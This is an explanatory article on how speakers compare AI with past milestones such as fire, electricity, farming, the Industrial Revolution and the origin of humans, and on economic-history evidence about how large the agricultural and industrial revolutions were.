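# Comparing AI with the agricultural revolution, the Industrial Revolution and the origin of humans: how past milestones are used to convey the size of technological change

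## Which past events is AI compared with, and where did the comparisons come from?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world greatly often convey the size of the change by comparing it with something from the past. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said at Davos in January 2018 that he thought of AI as "more profound than electricity or fire", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Kazakhstan in October 2026 that AI deserves to be called an industrial revolution because it can transform every industry and every country, according to 72news.ru's *Глава Nvidia предрек превращение ИИ в отдельную отрасль мировой экономики* (2026). The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already made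 a much larger comparison in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that humanity was on the edge of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth".

In these statements, electricity, fire, the Industrial Revolution and the rise of humans are reference points, meaning past events or technologies that a speaker names to convey how large another change is. Pichai and Huang run companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, which is a reason for some skepticism about their superlatives, but people well outside the industry now make such comparisons too. Brahmavihari Swami, a Hindu monk, ranked AI above fire, the light bulb and the wheel at a conference in October 2026, arguing that no earlier invention changes things "within us", as IANS's *‘AI only invention going to change things within us’* reported.

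### The events and their dates

Seven reference points recur, and they differ widely in age. The oldest is the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, roughly 6 to 7 million years ago. One branch led to today's chimpanzees and bonobos, and the other led, through a series of upright-walking and later large-brained species, to *Homo sapiens*, which appears in the fossil record about 300,000 years ago. Writers who refer more loosely to "the rise of humans" mean some part of this period, but they seldom say which.

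Archaeologists don't agree on when people first controlled fire. They have found burnt bone and plant ash from about a million years ago in a South African cave, but hearths become common only from about 400,000 years ago. Fire gave people cooked food, warmth, light and some safety from predators, and much later they used it to make pottery and metal.

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East, and people in China, New Guinea and the Americas later developed it independently. Hunters and gatherers settled beside their fields, stored food, and lived in far denser communities than before. Towns, states and writing followed over the next several thousand years.

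Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, although printers in China and Korea had used movable type long before. Books became cheap enough for many more people to own. In *We've Been Here Before*, a short history of doubts about new technology, Komninou (2026) credits the press with changing how people produced knowledge and who controlled it.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and historians usually date it from about 1760 to 1840. Coal and steam took over work that muscle, wind and water had done, spinning and weaving moved from cottages into factories, and output per person began a rise that has continued since. Electricity went on sale to the public in the 1880s, when the first public power stations opened in London and New York. Factories and homes in the richer countries took nearly half a century to adopt it. The internet grew out of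 a research network that the US Defense Department funded from 1969. The general public began using it in the 1990s with the World Wide Web, and copying and sending information soon cost almost nothing.

The past events compared with AI are of different kinds. Fire, printing, electricity and the internet are technologies, while the split between two lineages of apes is an evolutionary event. Farming and the Industrial Revolution are long transitions, each made up of many technologies and institutions that reinforced one another. The podcaster Lex Fridman made this point about farming to Pichai in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, noting that archaeologists speak of a "Neolithic package" because pottery, trade, social hierarchy and early government came along with the crops. Comparing AI with electricity matches one technology with another, but in the Industrial Revolution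 the natural counterpart of AI would be the steam engine rather than the whole transition.

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if businesses use it across the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, and the steam engine and the internet are usually included too. Huang argued in Kazakhstan that AI amounts to an industrial revolution because it is a general-purpose technology. That inference is questionable, because the internet also meets the three conditions and people disagree about whether it amounted to an industrial revolution.

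### Comparing sizes, drawing lessons and predicting

Someone who compares AI with a past event may be doing any of several things, often at once, and a listener who wants to check the claim has to separate them.

Pichai's comparison at Davos was about size. The simplest comparison of this kind claims that two changes are about equally large, whatever their causes or course, but Pichai put AI ahead. Checking such a claim requires a measure, and "profound" isn't one. Fridman did better when he asked Pichai to rank the inventions of the last 12,000 years by how much each had multiplied productivity. That question can be answered, at least in principle, though ranking the same inventions by lives saved might well give a different result.

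Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, used the mechanisation of farming to argue for retraining workers. When machines took over farm work, Ng reasoned, the United States rebuilt its education system into the schools and universities it has today, so it should now find a way to retrain people whose jobs go to software. He suggested paying the unemployed to study. This is a structural analogy, which claims that two changes work in the same way, so lessons from one apply to the other. The argument depends on whether displaced office workers can move into new jobs through education, as farmers' children did, and doesn't require AI to be as large a change as the mechanisation of farming.

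Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the range because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising the breakthrough within thirty years. The dates make his prediction possible to check, whether or not the comparison with the rise of humans is a good one.

Two similar-sounding slogans show why the distinction matters. Ng popularised "AI is the new electricity", while Pichai has held for years that AI is bigger than electricity. Suppose AI spreads from industry to industry over forty years, as firms slowly rearrange their work around it, and raises living standards half as much as electricity did. Ng's analogy would have been a good guide, but Pichai's ranking would have been wrong. Now suppose AI does little for most industries until a few systems begin to do scientific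 research better than any person, and the results then transform the world within ten years. Pichai would be right, and anyone who had planned by the history of electrification would have planned badly. A study of how quickly firms adopt AI is therefore relevant to Ng's analogy but has little bearing on Pichai's ranking.

The slogans can even contradict each other. According to Lynch, Ng expects AI to have an impact "similar" to that of electricity. If that is a comparison of size, it means the two impacts would be roughly equal, which Pichai denies.

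### Wiener's second industrial revolution

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm, because a labourer with a pick and shovel cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He thought the modern revolution would devalue the human brain in the same way, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. Skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first revolution, and he thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second, but the average person would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for.

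Wiener's argument is an unusually explicit structural analogy. He named the mechanism, price competition between a machine and a human faculty, and then substituted one faculty for another. He made no claim about whether the second revolution would be larger than the first. He acted on the analogy by taking his warning to the labour unions, where one or two senior people listened sympathetically but could do nothing with it.

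In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. The essay never ran. John Markoff told the story in the same newspaper more than sixty years later, in an article that BeyondTHC has reprinted. Markel disliked the first draft and asked for a rewrite. The editors then wanted to merge the two drafts but had no copy of the first, so they asked Wiener for it again while he was travelling in Mexico. He decided that retrieving it was too much trouble. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012.

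Wiener (1949), in *The Machine Age*, the unpublished essay, predicted that the new machines would replace human judgment at every level except a fairly high one, and that factories with practically no employees were close. He foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". People often quote the phrase without the condition attached to it. Wiener expected the cruelty if society combined the new machines with the value that the existing factory system placed on human beings, so his quarrel was with that valuation at least as much as with the machines. (Komninou dates the phrase to 1960 and has the newspaper turning the drafts down as too unsettling. Markoff, who worked from Wiener's papers, has the phrase in 1949 and an editor who feared that Wiener had lost some of his best material in the rewrite.)

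Wiener then worked out the analogy trade by trade in a popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in a chapter titled "The First and the Second Industrial Revolution". He thought automatic control would reach the wholesale grocer and the car maker but probably not the corner shop or garage, where the capital costs were too high for the scale or the work was too varied. Farm labourers had some protection because of the distances they covered and the weather. He expected demand for repetitive factory labour to end abruptly and permanently, causing unemployment far worse than in the depression of the 1930s. He was less gloomy in a later edition, after meeting business managers at two large gatherings who seemed to take the danger seriously.

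Wiener also referred to fire, decades before Pichai did, but he used it to draw a moral rather than to rank technologies. He recalled that the Greeks honoured Prometheus for bringing fire to humanity, yet in their myth the gods chained him to a rock for it. For Wiener, the story taught that people should approach any new power with fear and a sense of responsibility. The Time magazine article *Science* used the oldest reference point, crediting Wiener with seeing the new control machines as the most startling development in human evolution. That is the magazine's paraphrase, and Wiener's own argument kept to steam shovels and wages.

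### From "post-industrial society" to "fourth industrial revolution"

The comparison was interrupted for a good part of the time between Wiener and Huang, when many writers held that the industrial age was over. Simos, Konstantis and colleagues (2022) traced this change in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power* by reading around a hundred articles on computers and automation, published between the early 1960s and 2020 in *Science*, *Nature*, *Scientific American*, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*.

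They found that discussion from the early 1960s to the late 1980s centred on the "post-industrial society", an idea made famous by the sociologist Daniel Bell. He expected services to replace goods production as the core of the economy, information to count for more than muscle or energy, and class conflict to fade. On this view, computers were taking people out of the industrial world altogether, so people could learn little about them from the Industrial Revolution. One author in 1963 looked forward to factories without direct labour and a 15-hour working week, and argued that only socialism could bring this about without mass unemployment. Doubts were growing by the 1970s. Surveys found that assembly-line workers disliked their jobs as much as ever, and in 1987 two writers in the *New York Times* argued that the shift was only from one kind of industrial society to another.

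Industrial language then came back, and by the 2010s the articles were using the terms "artificial intelligence revolution" and, soon after, "fourth industrial revolution". Simos and colleagues list a December 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, among the first uses of the second term. Steam is usually said to have driven the first revolution, electricity the second, and computers and electronics the third. Wiener had counted only two, and his second was the one brought by the computer. The count evidently depends on where one chooses to divide the history, so the number in the label is weak evidence about the size of any change.

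Simos and colleagues examine how writers used the revived comparison. The line in their title comes from an article in *Science*, which said that steam power helped people with manual labour and AI will help them with intellectual labour. This is nearly the same as Wiener's pairing of arm and brain, except that Wiener wrote "devalue" instead of "help". Other articles explicitly reassured readers about jobs. The investor Marc Andreessen told the *New York Times* in 2014 that people a century from now would hold jobs nobody had yet invented, just as most people today do. Another contributor argued in 2015 that employment usually recovers after a technological revolution, and that nobody now blames the steam engine or the sewing machine for unemployment. Simos and colleagues object that such writers play down every difference between AI and earlier machines in order to fit AI into a familiar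 cycle, in which the economy destroys old jobs and creates enough new ones. They add that even if the cycle holds, the new jobs may not be good ones.

A minority of the articles disagreed. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, no longer believed that automation would always create new jobs. A 2014 *Scientific American* editorial pointed out that productivity had kept rising in recent decades while workers' incomes stalled. For most of the twentieth century, the two had risen together.

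The study is limited as evidence because Simos and colleagues interpret articles without counting them and cite only about a third of what they read. They also write from an openly critical position and call the dominant view "neoliberal". Still, the broad sequence is convincing. Because their collection begins in the 1960s, it can't show that the writers of the 2010s were reviving a comparison Wiener had made in 1947, and that they had reversed its moral. Wiener emphasised the labourer whom the steam shovel priced out of work, while the later writers emphasised the recovery that came afterwards. Both are parts of the history, so the structural analogy alone is not enough to decide whether to worry.

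### Electricity, then fire

Ng's version belongs to the same hopeful period. "We’re making this analogy that AI is the new electricity," he said in a talk recorded in insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). He argued that electricity had transformed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing one after another, and that AI had advanced far enough for him to see a clear path for it to transform many industries too. He told the Stanford audience Lynch wrote about that he could hardly think of an industry that AI would leave unchanged over the next several years.

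Ng's comparison of AI with electricity was more modest than it may sound today. He told the same audience that AI was still extremely limited beside human intelligence, that it would not someday control the human race, and that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was worried about job losses, which he thought talk of evil AI was helping to hide. Electricity fit these views because it had changed nearly everything without having aims of its own.

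Pichai's statement came less than a year later. Besides his remark at Davos, he said at a town hall event in San Francisco that AI was "one of the most important" things humanity was working on and more profound than, "I dunno, electricity or fire". The interviewer, Kara Swisher, stopped him there, according to a post by the blogger apicciano that quoted CNBC's report. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, reports that he then said fire kills people too. Humanity had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides, he said, and AI called for the same concern. This famous comparison of size therefore also contained a cautionary structural analogy, similar to Wiener's Prometheus.

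Pichai has used the same reference points since then, but his claim has become stronger. At the town hall, he called AI "one of the most important" things. On American television in 2023, he called it more profound than fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past". When Fridman later asked him about it, Pichai recalled saying that AI is the most profound technology humanity will *ever* work on, which also ranks it above every future invention, and he stood by that claim.

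Pichai also raised the best objection himself. He wondered aloud whether he had a recency bias about technology, like sports fans who tend to call the player in front of them the greatest of all time. He hadn't lived through the arrival of electricity. After an operation two years before, he had thought that anaesthesia must be the greatest invention ever.

Pichai still kept AI at the top because it is progressing very fast with no clear ceiling, can help to improve itself, and speeds up the making of new things in general. AI differs from electricity in all of these ways, so his ranking depends on AI *not* being the new electricity, at least in the respect he thinks most important. It also depends on AI improving itself, which had only partly happened by the summer of 2026, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had yet to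 reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can repeatedly build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

### The rise of humans

The idea of machines that improve themselves is much older than Pichai's use of it, and it led Vinge to the most distant reference point. He presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In it he quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, which also ranks its importance but without naming any past event.

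Vinge compared AI with the origin of humans and gave an argument for the comparison. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each adaptation has to be tried in the real world, where the failures die out. Humans can imagine what would happen if they acted in one way or another, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such mental simulations at much higher speed would bring an era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

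The comparison gives a size, a mechanism and a date. The mechanism matters most because Vinge infers the size from it. A change in how fast problems get solved had enormous effects last time, so it should again. There is reason to doubt this inference if something other than thinking speed set humans apart, such as language or the passing on of knowledge. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies to point to for what would happen a month or two after the breakthrough, and the one he offered was the rise of humankind.

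Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of superhuman minds, a point past which old models no longer work. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for accelerating progress in general, but Vinge thought that without superhuman minds the world would get only a glut of technical riches. The term has since entered ordinary business talk. Axios quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and his rival Elon Musk as saying in 2026 that the singularity is already under way.

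### Further back for bigger claims

The choice of past event depends on what the speaker expects AI to become. Sorting the statements by the age of the event, rather than by the year they were made, shows this pattern. Speakers did not simply choose older events over time, since Vinge wrote 24 years before Ng's talk and 25 years before Pichai's.

| Who, and when | Reference point | Start of the event | What the speaker expected |
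|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch, reporting Ng, 2017 | Electricity | 1880s | Tools that transform most industries and stay under human control |
| Wiener, 1947 | Industrial Revolution | About 1760 | Machines that take over routine judgment |
| Prakash, reporting Pichai, 2018 and 2023 | Fire (and electricity) | At least 400,000 years ago | A technology more important than any before it |
| Vinge, 1993 | Rise of humans | Up to 6 to 7 million years ago | Minds greater than human ones |

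Farming falls between steam and fire, and it is part of the discussion mainly because later writers paired it with the Industrial Revolution to define "transformative AI". The ordering is roughly logical, because an older event has the later ones among its consequences. Electric power came out of an industrial economy, that economy grew out of farming societies, and only humans farm in fields with tools and granaries. A speaker who wants an event larger than the Industrial Revolution therefore has to choose an earlier one. The logic isn't strict, since nobody argues that printing was a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution just because it came first.

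A speaker can also enlarge a claim without choosing an earlier event. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has likened the arrival of human-level AI to the advent of fire or electricity, according to Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*. On another occasion he expected a change "10 times bigger" than the Industrial Revolution, according to Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*.

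Some people reject comparisons between AI and past events altogether. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, told Cybernews in *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparisons with printing, the Industrial Revolution and the internet give a false sense of security. In late 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed any analogy with personal computers, the internet or railways as misleading because, he said, AI replaces human thinking (Mint, *Bill Gates calls AI "replacement for human cognition"*). Wiener had given much the same warning about computers in 1947, and had explained it by comparing them with a steam shovel.

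## How big were the agricultural and industrial revolutions?

"As big as the Industrial Revolution" can mean two very different amounts of growth. Output per person rose by about 29% in Britain between 1760 and 1831, on a widely used estimate, and more than thirtyfold worldwide between 1800 and 2000. People who expect AI to transform the world usually mean something like the thirtyfold rise, which took two centuries and drew on many inventions made after 1831. The agricultural revolution is harder to measure because it multiplied the number of people without making them richer, and it probably made them less healthy.

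### Six measures of how people live

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to measure the change in more than money. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which he posted as a personal project, he listed what seemed to him most basic to human well-being and looked for estimates of each from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He found nothing usable on happiness or on trust and friendship, because nobody measured them until recently. That left six measures of well-being and "empowerment", his word for people's ability to live as they want:

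- Life expectancy at birth stayed between about 25 and 30 years before industrialisation. By 2000 it was about 36 years higher.
- Output per person, in 1990 dollars, moved between about 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800. It then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. These figures come from the economic historian Brad DeLong.
- The share of people living above extreme poverty, meaning on more than about a dollar a day, was close to zero for nearly all of history and rose steeply after 1820.
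- Energy capture counts all the food, fuel and raw materials that a person uses in a day, in kilocalories. The historian Ian Morris estimated it for the leading regions of East and West. It crept upward until just after 1800 and then shot up in both.
- War-making capacity, also from Morris, stands in for technology in general. Muehlhauser reasoned that a society able to fly bombs around the world in hours can fly passengers too. All the differences between armies before 1800 are tiny beside the difference between any of them and a modern one.
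- The share of people living in a democracy was 0.69% in 1800 and climbed rapidly afterwards.

In *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser summarized his findings in one sentence: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." For scale, he reports that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

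The six curves provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because output, poverty and energy use overlap heavily. Muehlhauser lacked early data on life expectancy and poverty, so he drew the early parts of those curves as smooth, gently rising lines. The democracy curve is at exactly zero before 1800 because his dataset starts in that year. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused most of what followed, which he says is quite plausibly wrong. Even so, only an enormous error in the early figures would remove the jump in life expectancy.

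Muehlhauser later used the same chart in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to show how large a change his employer had in mind. He left farming off the chart because it mostly began before recorded history.

### Why the Black Death and the world wars barely show

Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population, the First World War 0.8%, the 1918 influenza 3.3% and the Second World War 2.9%, but none of these events is noticeable in his six curves. He rejected a common figure of 200 million deaths for the Black Death after tracing it to a 1988 magazine article that had added several pandemics together and gave no source.

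This is partly because five of his six measures are averages or shares, and a high death toll doesn't necessarily lower the output or energy use of the survivors. Life expectancy must have plunged during the plague, but it recovered fairly quickly, and his smoothed line leaves out such dips. Catastrophes reduce the number of people directly, but even on a chart of world population, the Second World War is only a small kink in a steep climb. Muehlhauser guesses that an event would have to kill about 15% of humanity before he would seriously worry about a reversal of the gains since 1800. He got this figure by multiplying the combined toll of the First World War and the influenza by four and rounding down, and he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

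World averages also hide large changes in single countries. England lost nearly half its people to the plague, which left the survivors with more land each. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) found that English output per person rose by 36% as a result and never fell back. If that estimate and the 29% figure are both right, the Black Death raised output per person in England by more than the classic Industrial Revolution did in Britain.

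### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared the two revolutions by how much each sped up growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he divided the whole human past into a few eras, which he calls modes. The world economy grows at its own steady rate in each mode. He gives this rate as a doubling time, which is how long output takes to double.

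Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two, so Hanson used a series that DeLong had estimated from population. In poor societies, population grows faster when people have more to live on, so population growth roughly indicates output per person. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, that start from about ten thousand people two million years ago. The resulting series had 54 data points.

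He then looked for the curve that missed these points by the least. He measured the misses in logarithms, so that an error of 10% counted the same for a tiny ancient economy as for a huge modern one. Simply adding four exponential curves together fit well, with an average error of 1.8%. One of the four had a doubling time of 58 years, however, and matched no era that he could name. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried three curves and a more flexible way of combining them:

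C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. If a is 1, the formula adds x and y. If a is very large, total output equals the larger of x and y, so the economy switches suddenly. If a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time.

With this formula the average error fell slightly, to 1.7%. The doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. The best value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry, so in Hanson's model the switch to farming was sharper. He thinks this makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

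Hanson asked what would happen if the economy changed modes once more and sped up by a similar factor. A doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would fall to 2.3 weeks with a 144-fold speedup and to 1.3 weeks with a 246-fold speedup. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

Those results are very sensitive to the 6.3 years, which nobody has observed. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time over the last century at about fifteen years and explains the gap by saying that the switch to industry isn't finished. With fifteen years in place of 6.3, industry is only about 60 times faster than farming, and the same calculation gives a doubling time of about thirteen weeks for the next mode. Hanson's model puts the midpoint of the switch to industry in 2020, when the formula implies growth halfway between the two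 modes, or about 5.5% a year, but the world economy has been growing at roughly 3%. He had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates, because the midpoint moved to 2060 when he fitted the model to data from before 1900. Still, if the industrial mode really has a doubling time of 6.3 years, the switch to it is behind the model's schedule. Two or three past speed-ups are also very few to extrapolate from, as Hanson more or less concedes by calling the suggestions "fantastic".

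### How good are the ancient numbers?

Hanson's model relies on disputed estimates for everything before about 1800. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed these estimates to test a rival account of history by the economist Michael Kremer, in which growth sped up continuously, in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that we are mostly ignorant about earlier growth.

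Garfinkel was criticizing Kremer, and he called Hanson's separate growth modes the neatest alternative. But Hanson used figures from DeLong, who had used the same population figures as Kremer, so the criticism also applies to Hanson's farming era.

In a long reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a calculation whose result depends heavily on a few guesses. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the time of Christ and 1700. At the same pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, which nobody believes. Growth must therefore have been slower before the time of Christ, and must have sped up long before the steam engine. But the population at the time of Christ is uncertain. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier ten thousand years, which is quite plausible, and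 the evidence for an early speed-up disappears. Christiano accepted this point, but still thought continuous acceleration was the simpler theory and fit the data since 1500 better. Garfinkel answered that those data include a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which fed a surge in population.

David Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. The growth rate can increase without rising in exact proportion to the size of the economy, and Roodman estimated that it rose with roughly the square root of that size. But he reported that output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with what his model predicted from data up to 1700, and he was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, argued that another great acceleration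 would be possible whether past growth sped up steadily or in episodes.

This dispute matters much more for farming than for industry. All sides agree that growth is far faster now than it was in 1500. To judge whether farming brought a comparable jump or was part of a long, uneven acceleration, researchers rely on population figures that may be wrong by half or more.

Ancient incomes are no better documented than ancient populations. Asterisk's *GDP* traces the standard figures for the Roman Empire to one 2009 paper, which had only one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt over a century. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared such early figures to the relics hawked around medieval Europe. The incomes of $90 to $200 in Muehlhauser's chart also seem odd, since the 2009 paper put the least a person could live on at about $400 a year in the same 1990 dollars. If incomes before 1800 were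 at least $400, the rise since then is about sixteenfold instead of thirtyfold.

Other corrections make the rise larger. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the average worker had to work 5.4 hours to buy an hour of bright light in 1800 but only 0.00012 hours in 1992, a fall of about 45,000-fold. Ordinary statistics largely exclude improvements of this kind. American real wages rose about 13-fold over the period by those statistics, and about 40-fold or 190-fold with Nordhaus's adjustments, depending on how many goods improved as light did. The industrial rise is huge on any of these figures, but they vary too much to justify quoting it to two digits.

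### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Economic historians no longer think that British growth took off abruptly in the late eighteenth century, as Wrigley (2003) describes in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British output per person grew by 87% between 1760 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth rates sharply downward, and Crafts's figures give the 29% quoted above. The estimates for the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so Britain must already have been much richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole supposed, with a total output about 60% larger.

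Growth had therefore started earlier, and newer work tries to say when. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared English wages with the size of the population. Wages rose when plague cut the population and fell when it recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity hadn't improved in the meantime. After that, wages and population began to rise together. On their estimates, productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Crafts and Mills find a late acceleration too. In their estimates, output per person grew by 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822, which means doubling in about 260 years, and by 1.03% a year afterwards, which means doubling in under 70. (Not everyone accepts a gradual start. Clark's figures leave English productivity no higher in the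 mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.)

Wrigley accepted that growth was slow but thought the growth rate did not show what was revolutionary. Before coal, nearly all heat, food and muscle power came from plants, so the amount of land limited the whole economy. Land used to grow firewood could not also grow grain. He estimated that British plants could in theory have captured at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that. British mines produced 287 million tons in 1913. Adam Smith had expected every successful country to grow rich and then stop growing, as the Netherlands was already doing, but England became the first to keep growing. Bouscasse and colleagues offer some support for Wrigley, since they attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land.

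The gradualists therefore dispute the start of the change but not its final size. The start still matters to anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution to convey what AI might do soon. For much of the classic period, fast population growth held wages down and many workers saw little gain. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, puts the great break in world history at 1870, a century after the usual starting date. His measure of humanity's technology, average income multiplied by the square root of population, grew by 0.33% a year in the century before 1870 and by at least 2.1% a year since. Muehlhauser allows for the delay by suggesting that the eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, long before most of them arrived.

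### More farmers, in worse health

Farming spread far more slowly than steam power. When the villagers of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were growing some of the first cereal crops, almost everyone else in the world was still hunting and gathering, according to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*. Foragers occupied all of Australia and the Arctic until quite recently. By DeLong's measure, technology grew 0.005% a year during the first five thousand years of farming, a rate at which it takes about 14,000 years to double.

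That seems to contradict the sharp break in Hanson's model, which he dates to about 4856 BC. Hanson explains that farming populations had already been growing at their own faster rate for several thousand years, but were too small a part of humanity to affect the total, so overall growth sped up only when farmers began to outnumber hunters. Even so, a curve with very few ancient data points is poor evidence that anything happened quickly. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report that many archaeologists now attribute apparent "revolutions" to gaps in the record or to changing conditions. One of the report's examples is a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites.

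DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, a set of notes for his graduate students, that people who took up wheat, rice and maize "got shorter, sicker, and more unequal". Jared Diamond made this view famous with a 1987 essay that called farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race, and the political scientist James Scott later extended the criticism to the early states that lived off grain farmers. The physical evidence comes from skeletons, which are shorter in badly fed populations because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Bones are an imperfect record, because an illness that kills quickly leaves no mark on them, and a skeleton with signs of disease may belong to someone tough enough to have survived for years. Muehlhauser considered using height as a measure but couldn't make a confident enough estimate for the whole world.

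Farming may have made life worse, yet farmers took over most of the world. The usual explanation follows the economist Thomas Malthus. An acre of crops feeds many more people than an acre of wild land, so more of the farmers' children survived, and the larger population consumed the extra food. Better technology therefore produced more people at about the same standard of living. DeLong summarizes human history as growth from ten thousand foragers to 200 million farmers to ten billion people in the industrial age.

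### The ranking depends on the measure

The table below compares the farming and industrial eras. It attributes all change from the start of farming to about 1800 to farming, which overstates farming's effect. The population figures are standard estimates of about 5 million people at the start of farming and 900 million in 1800. The 5 million is one of the figures Garfinkel would call a guess.

| Measure | Farming, to about 1800 | Industry, since about 1800 | Larger change |
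|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | No lasting rise | Sixteenfold to thirtyfold by 2000 | Industry |
| Population | About 180-fold | About ninefold | Farming as a multiple, industry in number of people added |
| Total output, from Hanson | About 190-fold | At least 590-fold | Industry |
| Speed-up in growth, from Hanson | 246 times | 144 times | Farming |
| Energy use per person, from Muehlhauser | Slow rise from 1000 BCE | Steep rise | Industry, as far as the data go back |
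| Health, from DeLong and Muehlhauser | Shorter and sicker people | About 36 more years of life | Industry, with farming a change for the worse |

The claim that AI will be a bigger change than farming therefore combines several different claims. AI could easily surpass farming's effect on output per person, which was almost zero, and never come close to its effect on population. Whether a change for the worse, as in the health row, can count as a big one depends on what "important" means.

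### Linear and logarithmic charts

The same numbers can look like an explosion or a slope, depending on the chart's scale. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If a linear chart of output per person is 20 centimetres tall and runs from zero to $6,539, the figure for 2000, every value from ancient times to 1800 falls within a strip about three millimetres high near the bottom. The booms and famines before 1800 look like a flat line, including a fall in incomes between 1000 and 1300 that Muehlhauser thinks probably felt awful to the people living through it.

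On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 3,000 to 6,000. If the same 20 centimetres run from $90 to $6,539 on this scale, the values before 1800 take up nearly four centimetres. Their ups and downs become visible, and the modern rise looks much less steep.

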